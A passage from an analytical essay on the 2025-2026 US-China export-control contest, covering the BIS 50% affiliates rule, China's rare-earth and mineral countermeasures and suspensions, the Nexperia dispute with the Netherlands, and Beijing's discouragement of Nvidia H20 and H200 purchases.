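The Chinese commerce ministry justifies these measures on national security grounds, much as BIS justifies its own. In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a researcher at an institute under the ministry calls China's latest suspension of the December 2024 ban a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". A government can suspend a genuine security measure as a concession, but four replies in such close succession are hard to explain by security reviews alone.

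### The affiliates rule

Companies on the Entity List had long been able to buy through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed. On 29 September 2025 BIS closed this route by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, counting their stakes together. If two listed firms owned 30% and 25% of a third company, for example, exporters would need a licence for that company too. The rule reached thousands of companies at once and applied in many industries besides chips.

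China answered on 9 October with a rule modelled on American ones. It required licences for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Beijing also said it would separately review licence applications connected with chips at 14 nanometres or below, which is close to BIS's threshold for logic chips. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, both governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year.

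The dispute also drew in the Netherlands, an American ally. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the BIS Entity List, so the affiliates rule covered it. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that its owner would move technology out of Europe. Court documents showed that American officials had earlier tied an exemption to replacing the company's Chinese chief executive, though the Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November.

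BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed the affiliates rule again, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. In early December, the 50% rule therefore does not apply to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, though exporters must still watch for diversion. BIS gave no reason for the delay. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects it with the truce, and China's announcements support this. On 9 November Beijing extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the latest round of trade talks. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports a similar extension for gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January. Alaska Native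 News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes analysts who say this extension roughly matches the timing of the truce.

This is strong evidence that the suspension, at least, served a bargaining aim. If officials thought in September 2025 that unlisted subsidiaries were supplying the Chinese military, the truce did nothing to reduce that risk. But BIS may not have written the rule as something to trade, because its security reasons could have been sincere but less important than rare earths. Beijing similarly suspended its wider mineral ban, but its ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force.

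### Refusing American chips

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 even though Washington had permitted them for civilian use, which suggests it does not think the controls are meant only to keep chips out of weapons. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would get its H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then urged Chinese firms to avoid it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had angered senior leaders and contributed to the guidance.

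Beijing treated the H200 similarly. When BIS eased its review in January 2026, Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing later reportedly withheld import permits for most of the chips, although its own AI companies were short of computing power. Because this policy hurt those companies, it is better evidence of Beijing's beliefs than its speeches are.

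Several beliefs could explain it, however. Chinese officials may have feared another sudden cut-off, wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, or hoped to be offered better chips if they held out. All three are reasonable responses to Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025. They also make sense if Lutnick meant what he said, because a policy of keeping Chinese buyers dependent works best when nobody announces it.

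### Assurances and actions

American assurances of a narrow purpose had little visible effect in Beijing. Seven weeks after Raimondo offered such an assurance in August 2023, BIS tightened the chip rules. The tightening was consistent with a military purpose, since BIS was closing gaps it had found. But the limits also applied to civilian companies, so a Chinese phone maker lost the same suppliers whether American officials feared military use or wanted a commercial lead. In 2024 BIS listed China's pursuit of an independent chip industry among its concerns, so a Chinese official could conclude that the United States opposed Chinese self-sufficiency without distrusting Raimondo.

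Chinese leaders also benefit from calling the controls containment, because it helps them justify subsidies and pressure on fabs to buy Chinese machines. They would probably say much the same in public even if they privately believed US assurances about the controls.

American explanations mattered more to allies. Dutch and Japanese ministers adopted the military rationale, which gave them a legal basis for acting. But the timing suggests that pressure also played a part. The two governments reached their understanding with Washington only after the United States had restricted its own firms, and the Dutch took over licensing of the two ASML machines after BIS had claimed that authority. Threats worked less well once they affected the allies' right to decide for themselves, as European ministers' reaction to the MATCH Act shows. The Dutch government, meanwhile, retreated within weeks of China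 cutting Nexperia's exports.

Both sides mixed threats with concessions in November 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote access rule, it said it was committed to promoting American technology worldwide for "legitimate commercial purposes". The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way. A week later, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban.
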